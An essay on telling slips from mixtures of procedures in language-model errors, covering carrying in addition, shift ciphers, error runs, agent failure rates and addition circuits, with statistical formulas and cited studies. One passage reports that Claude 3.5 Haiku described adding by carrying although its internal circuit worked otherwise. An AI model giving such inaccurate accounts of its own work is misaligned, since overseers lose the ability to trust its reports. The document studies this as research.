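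The model went from fixing half of the faults to fixing none, with the same weights and temperature. It would be hard to call that a failure of the model's knowledge. However, few people run a chatbot at T = 2, and the choice of method made little difference at the common setting of T = 1.

A sweep can separate errors that depend on the draw from errors that persist under greedy decoding, but neither group corresponds exactly to slips. Greedy errors may come from a wrong rule or from a right rule that the network cannot carry out. Errors that disappear at low temperature may come from one procedure that sometimes fails or from a second, less probable procedure. On 68 + 57, the 60/40 mixture would produce the same curve as a model that always used the addition procedure but dropped the carry 40% of the time, just as the two produced the same votes.

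## How slips and mixtures differ statistically

The two explanations of 115 have so far made the same predictions for a single sum, a vote and a temperature sweep. Writing them as formulas shows why their predictions agree and what kind of data could distinguish them.

On the slip hypothesis, the system follows one rule, f, but slips with probability e:

$$P(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} 1 - e & \text{if } y = f(x) \\ e \, E(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

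Here the error model, E, only has to divide the slips among the wrong answers, so its probabilities add up to 1. On the mixture hypothesis, there are several rules, and rule $f_i$ is in force a share $w_i$ of the time:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i \, [f_i(x) = y]$$

The bracket is 1 if the rule gives the answer y and 0 if it doesn't, so the formula adds up the weights of all the rules that give y. Real systems could combine mixtures and slips, with several rules and slips in each, but the pure forms are easier to compare.

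### Why one input cannot separate them

A flexible enough error model can reconcile any rule with a model's probabilities, so it can also turn a mixture into a single rule with slips. Take any mixture with a leading rule, $f_1$, whose weight is more than half. For an input x, let e(x) be the total weight of the rules that disagree with $f_1$ about x, and let E(y | x) be each other answer's share of that weight. In the slip formula, $f_1(x)$ then gets 1 − e(x), and every other answer gets the weight of the rules that give it. These are exactly the mixture's probabilities. (If no rule disagrees with $f_1$ about x, then e(x) is 0 and there are no slips to divide up.)

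The same rewriting works for every input if e and E can vary from one input to the next. For the earlier 60/40 mixture of adding with and without carrying, e has to be 0.4 for 68 + 57 and 0 for 23 + 45, which needs no carry. This uneven error rate reveals the second procedure only if we assume that real slips would be spread more evenly across inputs. All statistical evidence for distinguishing slips from mixtures depends on some assumption of this kind.

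### Where errors fall and what form they take

A procedure that never carries fails only on sums that need a carry. In two-digit sums, its wrong answers are exactly 10 too low, such as 115 instead of 125. A model that occasionally writes a random wrong digit should also sometimes fail on sums that need no carry, for example by answering 67 or 78 to 23 + 45.

If you choose the digits at random, 45% of two-digit sums need a carry from the units column. Suppose a model makes ten errors, all on sums that need this carry. If slips were equally likely on every sum, the chance of this would be $0.45^{10}$, or about 1 in 2,900. If all ten answers are also exactly 10 too low, random digit errors are hardly a serious explanation. When the correct answer is 125, for example, there are 26 ways to get a single digit wrong, and only one of them gives 115.

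But slips may depend on the input. On sums with one carry, a model that follows addition with an unreliable carrying step would make the same errors as a model that sometimes switches to a procedure without carrying. Sums with two carries help tell the models apart. The correct answer to 168 + 254 is 422. Missing one carry gives 412 or 322, and missing both gives 312. Suppose each carry fails independently 5% of the time. Both will fail in 0.25% of attempts, so 312 will make up about one in forty of the wrong answers. If the errors come from a procedure that never carries, all of them will be 312.

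Bie and colleagues ran a similar test on the long sums described earlier. They assumed that a model errs with a fixed probability p at each close carry (a column that sums to 9 or 10), regardless of how it did at the others. A sum with n close carries is then correct with probability $(1-p)^n$. They selected sums with exactly 15 close carries, typically about 75 digits long, and counted how many close carries a model got past before its first carrying error. The counts often matched the prediction closely, especially for Gemma 3 27B, although several models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry.

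This favors the explanation that the carrying step is unreliable. If some answers had come from a procedure that never carries, more of the first errors would have been at the first column that needed a carry. However, the test stops at the first error in each answer, so it doesn't show whether one carrying error makes another more likely.

Sometimes we can predict where a model will make an error but not what form the error will take. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) examines how Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B do sums such as 147 + 255 = 402. Both models write the answer one digit at a time from the left, so to write the 4, they have to determine whether the tens column will produce a carry. The tens digits sum to 9, so this depends on the units. The paper proposes that the models look only one column ahead and guess when that column sums to 9. In tests on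 five sets of 100 sums, the models struggled with the first digit in exactly the two sets where the tens digits summed to 9.

They also calculated that this procedure should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, and the two models scored between 94.6% and 98.0%. This agreement is weaker evidence than the location of the errors, because the calculation treats all 19 possible column sums as equally common. Two random digits sum to 9 one time in ten, so guessing in those cases should give an accuracy of about 95%.

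Whether these errors are slips depends on which rule the models were following. If the rule was addition, the errors are slips that depend heavily on the input. If the rule was to look one column ahead and otherwise guess, 302 is as correct under that rule as 402. In both cases there is no second procedure, even though the errors are as concentrated as a second procedure would make them.

### Runs of twenty sums

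Suppose you repeatedly give a model 20 sums in a row, all of which need a carry, and 95% of its answers are right overall. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being a slip, a run will be perfect with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, and will contain exactly one error with probability $20 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{19}$, or about 38%. If the model instead drops every carry in 5% of runs and none in the others, 95% of runs will be perfect and 5% will have all 20 answers wrong.

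| Wrong answers in a run of 20 | Independent slips | Every carry dropped in 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 95% |
| 1 | 38% | 0% |
| 2 | 19% | 0% |
| 3 to 19 | 8% | 0% |
| 20 | about 1 in $10^{26}$ | 5% |

In both columns, each sum taken separately has a 5% error rate, and the average run has one error. But the runs look very different, and a few dozen would be enough to tell the columns apart. The joint distribution of the answers in a run can therefore contain evidence that is missing from the separate distributions of those answers.

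Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, note that a single prediction of an outcome with two values is ambiguous. If a model gives the next coin flip a 50% chance of heads, it may be predicting a fair coin, or it may be giving equal weight to a coin with two heads and one with two tails. A sequence of flips generated by the model can distinguish the two cases.

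Runs of three questions can be enough to identify a mixture. Suppose each run uses one of two procedures, and the answers within a run are independent once you know which. With two questions, there are five unknowns (the weight of one procedure, and each procedure's success rate on each question), but the joint results supply only three independent frequencies. With three questions, there are seven unknowns and seven independent frequencies. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) uses a theorem by Kruskal to show that three observed variables generally determine all the unknowns in models of this kind, apart from which hidden class gets which label. The exceptions include questions on which both procedures do equally well, such as 23 + 45.

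With independent slips, the chance of a perfect run shrinks exponentially with its length, from 36% for 20 sums to 0.6% for 100. If the model picks one procedure for the whole run, the chance stays at 95% however long the run is.

These differences can appear only if all the sums are asked in one conversation. A language model retains nothing between separate requests, so if each sum gets a new conversation, the errors will be independent on either hypothesis. Runs also can't be used to detect a mixture that chooses its procedure anew for every sum, as the 60/40 model does, because it would produce the same pattern as independent slips in carrying.

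Runs separate the hypotheses only if you rule out contrived versions of each. A slip could be a lapse that lasts for a whole run. And you can describe independent slips on a particular set of 20 sums as a mixture of $2^{20}$ rules, about a million, one for each possible pattern of right and wrong answers.

### Trembling hands and changing preferences

Economists faced a similar problem when they found that people offered the same choice between two gambles twice often chose differently the second time. One explanation is that each person has a fixed preference but sometimes picks the other gamble by mistake. Another is the random-preference model, in which each person's preference varies, but they always pick the gamble they prefer at the time.

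The explanations differ most when one gamble dominates the other, meaning it is at least as good in every respect and better in some. No one with sensible preferences would prefer the dominated gamble, so people could choose it only by mistake. These choices are like sums without a carry, for which both procedures give the same answer.

*Testing Different Stochastic Specifications of Risky Choice* (Loomes and Sugden, 1998) compared the explanations in an experiment where participants answered each problem twice. A model with a constant error rate generally did badly. The random-preference model could not account for the few people who chose dominated gambles. A third model, which adds noise to how people value the gambles, predicted more of these choices than occurred. The results suggest that choices mostly reflect a mixture of preferences, with occasional slips, or trembles.

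Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, showed that overall percentages can hide whether a person's choices are consistent. Suppose someone chooses between A and B, B and C, and A and C in each of 100 blocks of trials. In one of Birnbaum's examples, the choices in every block fit a ranking, with 33 blocks fitting A > B > C, 33 fitting C > A > B, and 34 fitting B > C > A. In another, the choices in every block are circular. The person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A in 66 blocks, and has the opposite preferences in the other 34. A beats B in 66% of blocks in both examples, and the other two percentages differ by only one point. To tell the examples apart, you have to look at the three choices in each block together.

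Birnbaum prefers a model in which people have fixed preferences within a block but make independent errors. If a share p of people truly prefer the safe gamble and each choice has an error rate e, then

$$P(\text{safe both times}) = p(1-e)^2 + (1-p)e^2$$

and people reverse their choice with probability 2e(1 − e). The number of reversals therefore reveals the error rate, without anyone having to decide which choice was the mistake.

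Of 327 people who chose twice between the same two gambles, 181 chose the safe one both times, 75 chose the risky one both times, and 71 switched. If each person had a fixed preference and sometimes slipped, the switches imply an error rate of about 12%. If everyone had instead drawn a fresh choice from the same probabilities each time, only about 143 people would be expected to choose safe twice and 37 risky twice. Across all ten pairs of gambles tested, the data were compatible with independent errors, while statistical tests rejected independent choices.

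Much of this pattern comes from differences between people, as Birnbaum acknowledges, so it shows little about whether any one person's preferences change. Birnbaum argued separately that people's preferences do change, because in another experiment 15 of 18 people gave more similar answers in blocks that were closer together. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) dispute Birnbaum's later tests of the same question in *Birnbaum's (2012) statistical tests of independence have unknown Type-I error rates*, partly because nobody knew how often those tests would give a false alarm.

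If you ask a language model for 68 + 57 twice in one conversation, it may copy its earlier answer. Experimenters put other questions in between so that people will forget their first answer, but a model can still read everything in its context. A different sum that also needs a carry is a better second question.

Birnbaum also suggests replacing the name "trembling hand" with "trembling brain", because people can misread a gamble or forget its value before they press a button. A noisy carry inside the network would be a "trembling brain" error, whereas an error introduced by the sampler is closer to a "trembling hand".

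### Competing grammars

A mixture need not contain any mistakes. English speakers once asked "Know you him?" and now ask "Do you know him?", but for a long period they used both forms. Variable rules would treat the choice as a probability within one grammar. Kroch (1989), in *Reflexes of Grammar in Patterns of Language Change*, instead explained changes like this by competition between grammatical options or whole subsystems, noting that bilinguals switch fluently between systems even within a sentence. On this account, a writer who used both forms on one page had not slipped, because each form was correct in one of the grammars.

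Kroch looked for evidence of this competition in how the new form spread. If p is the share of the new form at time t, then in each grammatical context

$$\ln \frac{p}{1-p} = k + st$$

where k sets the starting level and s is the speed of the change. Kroch's constant rate hypothesis says that k can differ between contexts but s is the same in all of them. For example, suppose the new form starts at 10% in one context and 50% in another, and its odds triple over a century. It will reach 25% in one and 75% in the other. The percentages rise by different amounts, but the odds grow at the same rate, as you would expect if one underlying option were replacing another everywhere.

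Kroch found that contexts changed at the same rate in several cases, including the rise of "do". An earlier theory had predicted faster change in the contexts that favored the new form. The contexts that changed together shared an abstract structure rather than a particular word. But contexts can change at the same rate for other reasons, and competing grammars don't always produce exactly parallel curves.

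Researchers could apply this test to versions of a language model saved at different stages of training. If the odds of a dropped carry fell at the same rate in short sums, long sums and word problems, this would suggest that a single regularity was weakening in all three.

### Context and hidden tasks

A mixture's weights may also depend on what the model has just read. If you show a model a few examples of a task, it will often continue the task without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that the model infers a hidden concept, or task, from the prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3's most probable continuation of "Marie Curie was" is "Polish", because the examples suggest that the task is to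 give nationalities. For a list of separate tasks, their formula is

$$P(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{\text{task}} P(\text{output} \mid \text{task, prompt}) \, P(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt})$$

The weights in the mixture formula can depend on the prompt. Suppose a model starts with a weight of 95% on ordinary addition and 5% on adding without carrying. Suppose also that ordinary addition, because of slips, gives 28 for 19 + 19 with probability 0.02, while adding without carrying always gives 28. If the prompt contains 19 + 19 = 28, the odds for adding without carrying become (0.05 × 1)/(0.95 × 0.02), or about 2.6 to 1, so its weight rises to 72%. A second example of the same kind raises it to over 99%. An example such as 23 + 45 = 68 barely changes the weights, because both procedures give that answer.

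Xie and colleagues proved that, with enough examples in the prompt, a model's most probable output becomes the best possible prediction for the task. They assumed that the model fits its training text perfectly, that the text comes from a mixture of simple statistical processes, and that the task is one of those in the mixture. The proof also requires the examples to distinguish the task from the others in the mixture by more than the noise from the prompt's unusual format. They then trained small networks on artificial text with this structure, and the networks learned from examples in the prompt. The hidden concepts in the training text were crucial to this ability.

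If a model had only one rule and a fixed slip rate, examples without carrying would not change its answers. A shift is therefore evidence that the model can use a second procedure, but it doesn't show that this procedure produced the occasional 115 when the prompt had no examples.

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) measured such shifts in Llama-3.1-8B. They showed the model up to 128 yes-or-no answers in the voice of some persona, such as a narcissist. With more of these answers, the probability of answering in character rose slowly, then quickly, then leveled off. They also pushed the network's internal activity toward the persona, which moved the whole curve. A formula that adds the two effects in log odds predicted results it had not been fitted to, with a correlation of 0.98. This is strong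 evidence that two weighted patterns describe the behavior well, but a smooth curve of this shape could have other causes.

Later research has both supported and limited the hidden-task account. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found that models trained on mixtures of tasks behave like a weighted average of two predictors, one that has memorized the training tasks and one that generalizes beyond them. *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* (2024) considers whether models only select tasks they met in training, learn new ones, or combine familiar ones. If models combine tasks, the mixture has no short, fixed list of rules. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) divides a model's error into its distance from an ideal Bayesian predictor and the remaining uncertainty about the task. The uncertainty shrinks as the context grows, but the distance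 may not be small for a particular chatbot.

Falck and colleagues tested whether real models behave this way. If the order of the data doesn't matter, a Bayesian predictor must satisfy the martingale property, which means that its predictions don't change on average as it generates more data. In the example where 5% of runs drop every carry, the chance of a dropped carry on the second sum becomes 100% after a dropped carry and 0% after a correct answer, but the average is still 5%, even for the 20th sum. Falck and colleagues tested models including GPT-4 and Llama 2 on simple artificial data, such as sequences of 0s and 1s. The property held over short sequences, but the predictions drifted in longer ones. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. This rules out the exact version of the account for long sequences, but examples could still shift a model's weights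 in roughly the way that Xie and colleagues describe. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) continues this work by applying the test to a model's successive predictions as it reads its own output.

### When one error leads to another

The most serious difficulty in interpreting runs is that an early error may cause later ones, and the martingale property helps with this too. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Most of the models were almost always right on the first turn, but even Qwen3-32B, the best of those tested without written reasoning, made at least one error in 15 turns more than half the time. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, even though a turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly,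 whether or not that total was right.

To find out why, they rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, an effect they call self-conditioning. Larger models showed it too, but models that reasoned in writing before answering were largely unaffected. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the conversation explains part of the decline. The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that Qwen3 models of the same sizes could keep a written counter that only went up by 1 each time.

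Self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely, causes errors to cluster. Errors would also cluster if the model sometimes followed a second procedure. But if it simply chose between two fixed procedures at the start of each run, its average error rate would be the same at turn 100 as at turn 1, provided the steps were equally hard. Sinha and colleagues found that the error rate rises, which doesn't fit such a mixture.

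The distinction is less clear for a language model than for a person. A person can decide to use a different method before writing anything down, but two runs of a model on the same prompt differ only in the sampler's random draws (rounding aside). If the model answers with no written reasoning, a run that drops every carry must therefore start with an ordinary draw of a wrong answer, and the network must then drop more carries in response to that answer. In the example with weights of 95% and 5%, a single answer of 28 makes the no-carry procedure the more probable one for the next sum.

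You could test this by inserting one dropped carry into the conversation and checking what kind of errors follow. If the model keeps dropping carries but still gets 23 + 45 right, which needs no carry, it has probably switched to a second procedure. If it starts making varied errors on all kinds of sums, the dropped carry has made it less reliable without giving it a new rule.

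## What experiments on model errors have found

Few researchers have tried to separate slips from mixtures, but several have studied closely how models go wrong on tasks with one exact answer. Some of the most revealing studies used shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl", and moving each letter back 13 places decodes it. The procedure is the same for every shift and message, so someone who can decode "fgnl" should have little trouble with a different word or a shift of 12.

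### Common shifts and likely sentences

In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 100 sentences encoded with each of the 25 possible alphabet shifts. They told it which shift to undo and had it answer without written reasoning. GPT-4 decoded 82% of the sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It decoded at least half with a shift of 13, and less than 3% with any other shift. In a large sample of web text, 1, 3 and 13 are the most common shifts. Tutorials use 1 and 3 (Julius Caesar used 3), and people on internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers.

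This is hard to explain as a single rule applied with occasional mistakes. A system that counted letters and sometimes miscounted should do better on a shift of 2 than on a shift of 3, which takes more counting. GPT-4 seems instead to have learned separate skills for the shifts it had often seen. Its results on sorting were similar. It put 80% of word lists into alphabetical order but only 32% into reverse alphabetical order, which comes up about 150 times less often in web text. With numbers, where the two orders come up about equally often, it scored 82% for ascending and 80% for descending.

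The message mattered too. With a shift of 13, GPT-4 decoded 51% of ordinary sentences from a news site but only 13% of sentences with scrambled words. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' theorem:

$$P(\text{message} \mid \text{code}) \propto P(\text{code} \mid \text{message}) \, P(\text{message})$$

For a cipher, the first factor on the right should be 1 for the correct message and 0 for all others, so how common the message is shouldn't matter. But if the network's decoding is uncertain, several messages remain possible, and the more common wording has an advantage. With a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

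Here both influences act on every answer, so you multiply their probabilities instead of adding them as in the mixtures considered so far, where a system follows one procedure or another. Suppose decoding the letters makes "staz" 9 times as likely as "stay", but "stay" is 1,000 times as common. Multiplying gives odds of about 111 to 1 for "stay". A system that decoded half the time and guessed a common word the other half would write "staz" in about 45% of its answers, but one that combined the two influences would almost never write it. A preference for likely text can therefore override a rule nearly every time, even if the system always applies the rule.

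### Four predictions about written decoding

In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4 decode seven-letter words written in a shift cipher. It scored zero at most shifts without written steps, and averaged 32% when it decoded one letter per line before giving the whole word. The researchers compared its accuracy with what four kinds of processing would produce.

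| Kind of processing | Predicted accuracy | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Applying the rule exactly | 100% at every shift | far below 100% |
| Applying the rule with noise in each step | lower when letters have further to move | fell from a shift of 1 to 12, then recovered at high shifts |
| Remembering familiar shifts | much higher at 13 | spiked at 13 |
| Favouring likely answers | higher for common words | 70% for the likeliest words and 26% for the least likely, at a shift of 13 |

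If moving a letter one place fails 1% of the time, a seven-letter word comes out right 93% of the time at a shift of 1 but only 43% of the time at a shift of 12. High shifts get easier again because moving back 25 places is the same as moving forward one. A shift of 13 should therefore be the hardest, so the spike in accuracy there is good evidence of memory. A statistical analysis of GPT-4's answers found that the number of places to move, the familiarity of the shift and the probability of the answer each had a clear effect on accuracy after accounting for the others.

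GPT-4's written steps show how these influences interact. With 100 likely words and a shift of 13, it got 70 words right, but for 55 of those it had written at least one wrong letter in its steps. With 100 unlikely words and a shift of 4, it wrote all the letters correctly 21 times but then gave a wrong word in 14 of those cases. So a correct answer is weak evidence that GPT-4 followed the procedure it wrote out, and a wrong answer doesn't show that the procedure failed.

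Some of the wrong letters followed a pattern. To undo a shift of 20, you can move each letter back 20 places or forward 6. GPT-4 sometimes moved letters back 6, which turns "u" into "o" instead of "a". It may have been following a second procedure, since moving back 6 correctly undoes a shift of 6. It may also have confused the two methods for undoing a shift of 20, combining the direction of one with the distance of the other. Knowing whether all seven letters of a word tended to go wrong together would help distinguish these explanations, but Prabhakar and colleagues pooled the letters from different words.

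The best evidence that GPT-4 had a general procedure comes from a version of the shift-cipher task that used numbers instead of letters. GPT-4 had to subtract the shift from each number, wrapping around at 26, which is the same operation, and it was nearly perfect at every shift. If its errors on letters were slips, then it had the general procedure, and something about letters and words interfered. But GPT-4 may have had a procedure for numbers and never used it on letters. When prompted to convert each letter to a number, subtract and convert back, it did better, though it still did best at a shift of 13.

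### Errors that remain at temperature zero

Both studies set the temperature to 0, so these errors did not come from random sampling. Whenever GPT-4 wrote a wrong letter, that letter was its most probable token at that point, except in near-ties where rounding can change the result. Random sampling would have added many more errors. With a shift of 13, Prabhakar and colleagues report 30% accuracy at temperature 0 and 0.33% at temperature 1. But setting the temperature to 0 can't remove noise from the calculations inside the network that produce the probabilities.

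GPT-4's errors are "noise" here only in the sense that they look random when you compare different words. At temperature 0, it would make the same mistake on the same word every time, whereas a person who miscounts once may count correctly the next time. None of these errors would count as slips if a slip had to go away on a second try, but they can still be slips in the sense used so far, provided GPT-4 was following the decoding rule at all.

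### Later reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in 2024, writes a long hidden chain of reasoning before it answers. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that o1 decoded shift ciphers much better than GPT-4, but its accuracy still varied with the probability of the message, from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It handled shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the message was likely, but did worse with 12 than with 13 when the message was less likely.

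The preview model formed acronyms almost perfectly from both the first letters of words (100%) and the second letters (99.9%), but it used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters, which people rarely use to form acronyms. A model can therefore apply a general rule correctly to familiar and unfamiliar cases while needing more reasoning for the unfamiliar ones, which people also find harder.

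By 2025, models had nearly solved the easier versions of the cipher task. *Strategy-Induct* (Chen, Huang and Chen, 2026) tested words from the most likely group at all 25 shifts. OpenAI's o3-mini got 98.4% right at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4o. The test left out unlikely words, so it doesn't show whether o3-mini still favoured likely answers. With a different prompt, o3-mini's score fell to 24.6%. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to wrongly formatted answers, so most of those failures were probably not decoding mistakes.

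*CipherBank* (2025) compared accuracy with a measure of how many characters would have to change to correct an answer. Reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were often wrong but close, which suggests that they understood the cipher but made mistakes in applying it. Ordinary chat models more often wrote coherent text with the wrong structure, which looks more like the preference for likely wording that McCoy and colleagues found in GPT-4.

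A similar conflict arises when a model works out who did what in a sentence with nested clauses, because it can follow the grammar or guess what is plausible. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025), reasoning raised Claude's score on hard questions about very complex sentences from 18.0% to 58.8% when the sentences were plausible, and from 15.6% to 60.8% when they were implausible. Overall, reasoning tended to help Claude more with implausible sentences, but it helped Gemini and DeepSeek more with plausible ones. Reasoning therefore doesn't always make a model rely less on plausibility.

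### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Most chatbots sample their answers, so their errors can also vary from one run to the next. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually drew at least 30 samples per question and divided the error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias measures how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from each other. A model that answers 68 + 57 with 115 every time has bias but no variance. The study's main measure, error-incoherence, is variance as a share of total error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and approaches 1 if its errors are entirely inconsistent.

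The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the open Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions that led to longer reasoning. Those questions also tend to be harder, so the researchers split the samples for each question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer half had a clearly higher share of variance, although its accuracy was about the same. This doesn't show that longer reasoning causes inconsistency, since a model may write more because it has become confused. Giving models a larger reasoning budget reduced variance's share of the error, but the effect was small compared with the difference between the two halves.

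Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. As model size increased, the share of errors due to variance fell on easy questions and stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment with small networks trained to imitate a simple optimization procedure, variance came to account for most of the error as the networks grew.

It is tempting to read variance as slips and bias as a wrong rule, but neither reading is safe. Suppose a model gives one of two answers to a sum and is right with probability p. If you represent the right answer as (1, 0) and the wrong one as (0, 1) and use squared error, then

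$$\text{bias}^2 = 2(1-p)^2, \qquad \text{variance} = 2p(1-p)$$

The total is 2(1 − p), so the variance share is p. The mixture that adds correctly 60% of the time and never carries the other 40% has a share of 60%. So does a model that always uses the addition procedure but drops the carry 40% of the time. If the mixture used the no-carry procedure only 3% of the time, the share would be 97%, even though every error would be the same wrong answer, 115.

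Hägele and colleagues asked a different question, whether capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving unpredictably. For that question, it matters that the errors vary, whatever the cause. But a system that switched between two definite wrong goals would also have high variance, and might be more dangerous than one that was only unreliable.

Bias can also come from noise. If you repeated the same prompt at temperature 0, GPT-4's mistakes on ciphers would count as pure bias, yet Prabhakar and colleagues attribute many of them to noisy steps. Hägele and colleagues partly avoid this problem on multiple-choice questions by also varying the worked examples in the prompt, so the network does a different calculation each time.

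### Whether errors come at a constant rate

A model that follows one rule and slips independently at each step should fail at a constant rate as a task goes on. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that AI agents behave roughly like this. An agent that completes half of the tasks that take a person an hour should then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks.

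Ord used data from the evaluation organisation METR, whose study *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) estimated the length of task each model could complete half the time. If the failure rate stayed constant during a task, the length a model could complete 80% of the time should be about a third of that. METR found it was only a quarter to a sixth. In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant-rate hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve to the data, in which the failure rate fell as tasks went on.

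But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make a constant failure rate look like a falling one, as Ord's original essay warned in a footnote. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of failing in each minute of an easy task and a 10% chance in each minute of a hard one, and half the tasks of every length are easy. It will complete 63% of ten-minute tasks, 47% of twenty-minute tasks and 39% of thirty-minute tasks. If you treat these figures as the agent's progress through a single task, 37% of runs seem to fail in the first ten minutes, 25% of the remaining runs in the next ten, and 17% of those still left in the ten after that, though the failure rate never changes within any task.

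Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that this ambiguity affects a family of curves that researchers fit to such data. A curve that suggests a falling rate can come from constant rates, or even from rates that rise within each task. Running the agent twice on the same task helps distinguish these cases, because differences between tasks make the two results agree more often. In the example with easy and hard tasks, both attempts at a twenty-minute task succeed 34% of the time, compared with 22% if all the tasks were equally hard.

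With this method, Zhao found no evidence in METR's data that failure rates fall within a task, and some evidence that they rise for the strongest models. This conclusion holds only if the early steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this assumption by giving the reasoning model Qwen3-8B a starting number and two lists, and asking it to repeatedly multiply by an entry from one list and add an entry from the other. The 24-step problems were identical to the first 24 steps of the 48-step problems. Qwen got all the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the problem ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when it continued to 48. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop when tested with 48 and 96 steps.

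Most of Qwen's drop in accuracy came from the longer lists in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens. When Zhao asked for the last 24 steps as a new problem with the correct starting value, the error rate returned to about the level of a short problem. (The system that solved the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi puzzle similarly used a separate request for each move.) Since the rule for each step was the same in both versions, and Qwen usually applied it correctly in the short one, the extra errors are best explained as slips. But the slip rate depended on the rest of the prompt, so a rate measured on short problems would not hold for long ones.

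### Whether errors lead to more errors

An early error can also make later ones more likely, as Sinha and colleagues showed by planting wrong answers in a model's running totals. Even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 showed the effect, though they were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. The Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show it, even when every earlier answer was wrong, perhaps because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. In models that did not reason, removing the history reduced the effect.

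*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) reports a less favourable result for reasoning models. They were more accurate than ordinary models, but they were also less likely to get an item right when more of the earlier items were wrong. This could be because the errors spread or because some problems were harder throughout, two explanations that Ord warned against confusing. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by planting the errors themselves, so their result is better evidence on whether errors spread, at least for running totals.

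Reasoning models can also carry out many steps without an error. Sinha and colleagues measured how many values a model could add up in one reply with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude Sonnet 4 432. If GPT-5's errors were independent and any error spoiled the total, it made about one error per 10,000 steps. That rate fits a rule followed with rare errors much better than GPT-4's cipher results do, though a correct total doesn't show which procedure produced it.

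### The circuits behind addition

To find the procedure a model uses to add numbers, researchers have traced which parts of the network, together called a circuit, produce the answer. Some researchers describe a fairly general method for addition, and others a collection of partial heuristics.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that models add using a general method that involves no carrying. In three medium-sized models, they found that the network represents numbers partly as positions on circles, like the hands of a clock. To add 68 and 57 on a circle with ten positions, where each unit is 36°, the model would place 68 at 288° and 57 at 252°. The angles add up to 540°, which is the same position as 180°, so the sum must end in 5. A circle with 100 positions gives the last two digits, 25, and a representation of the number's overall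 size distinguishes 25 from 125.

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found that language models do arithmetic using a "bag of heuristics". Many of the neurons that mattered for arithmetic responded to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and raised the logits of answers that fit it. None of these neurons computed the sum alone, but their combined effect gave the correct answer the highest logit.

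Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found that Claude 3.5 Haiku used two parallel routes to add 36 and 59 (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). One route estimated the size of the sum, while the other determined that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described adding the units and carrying the 1.

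These findings may be compatible. A neuron that favours answers ending in 5 could be responding to one of ten positions on a circle, so what looks like a heuristic in one neuron might be part of a general method in the whole network. The noisy carry estimates that Wen and colleagues described in Qwen3-4B are also a general method, though an imprecise one. The studies cover different models and sums of different lengths, and networks need not all add in the same way.

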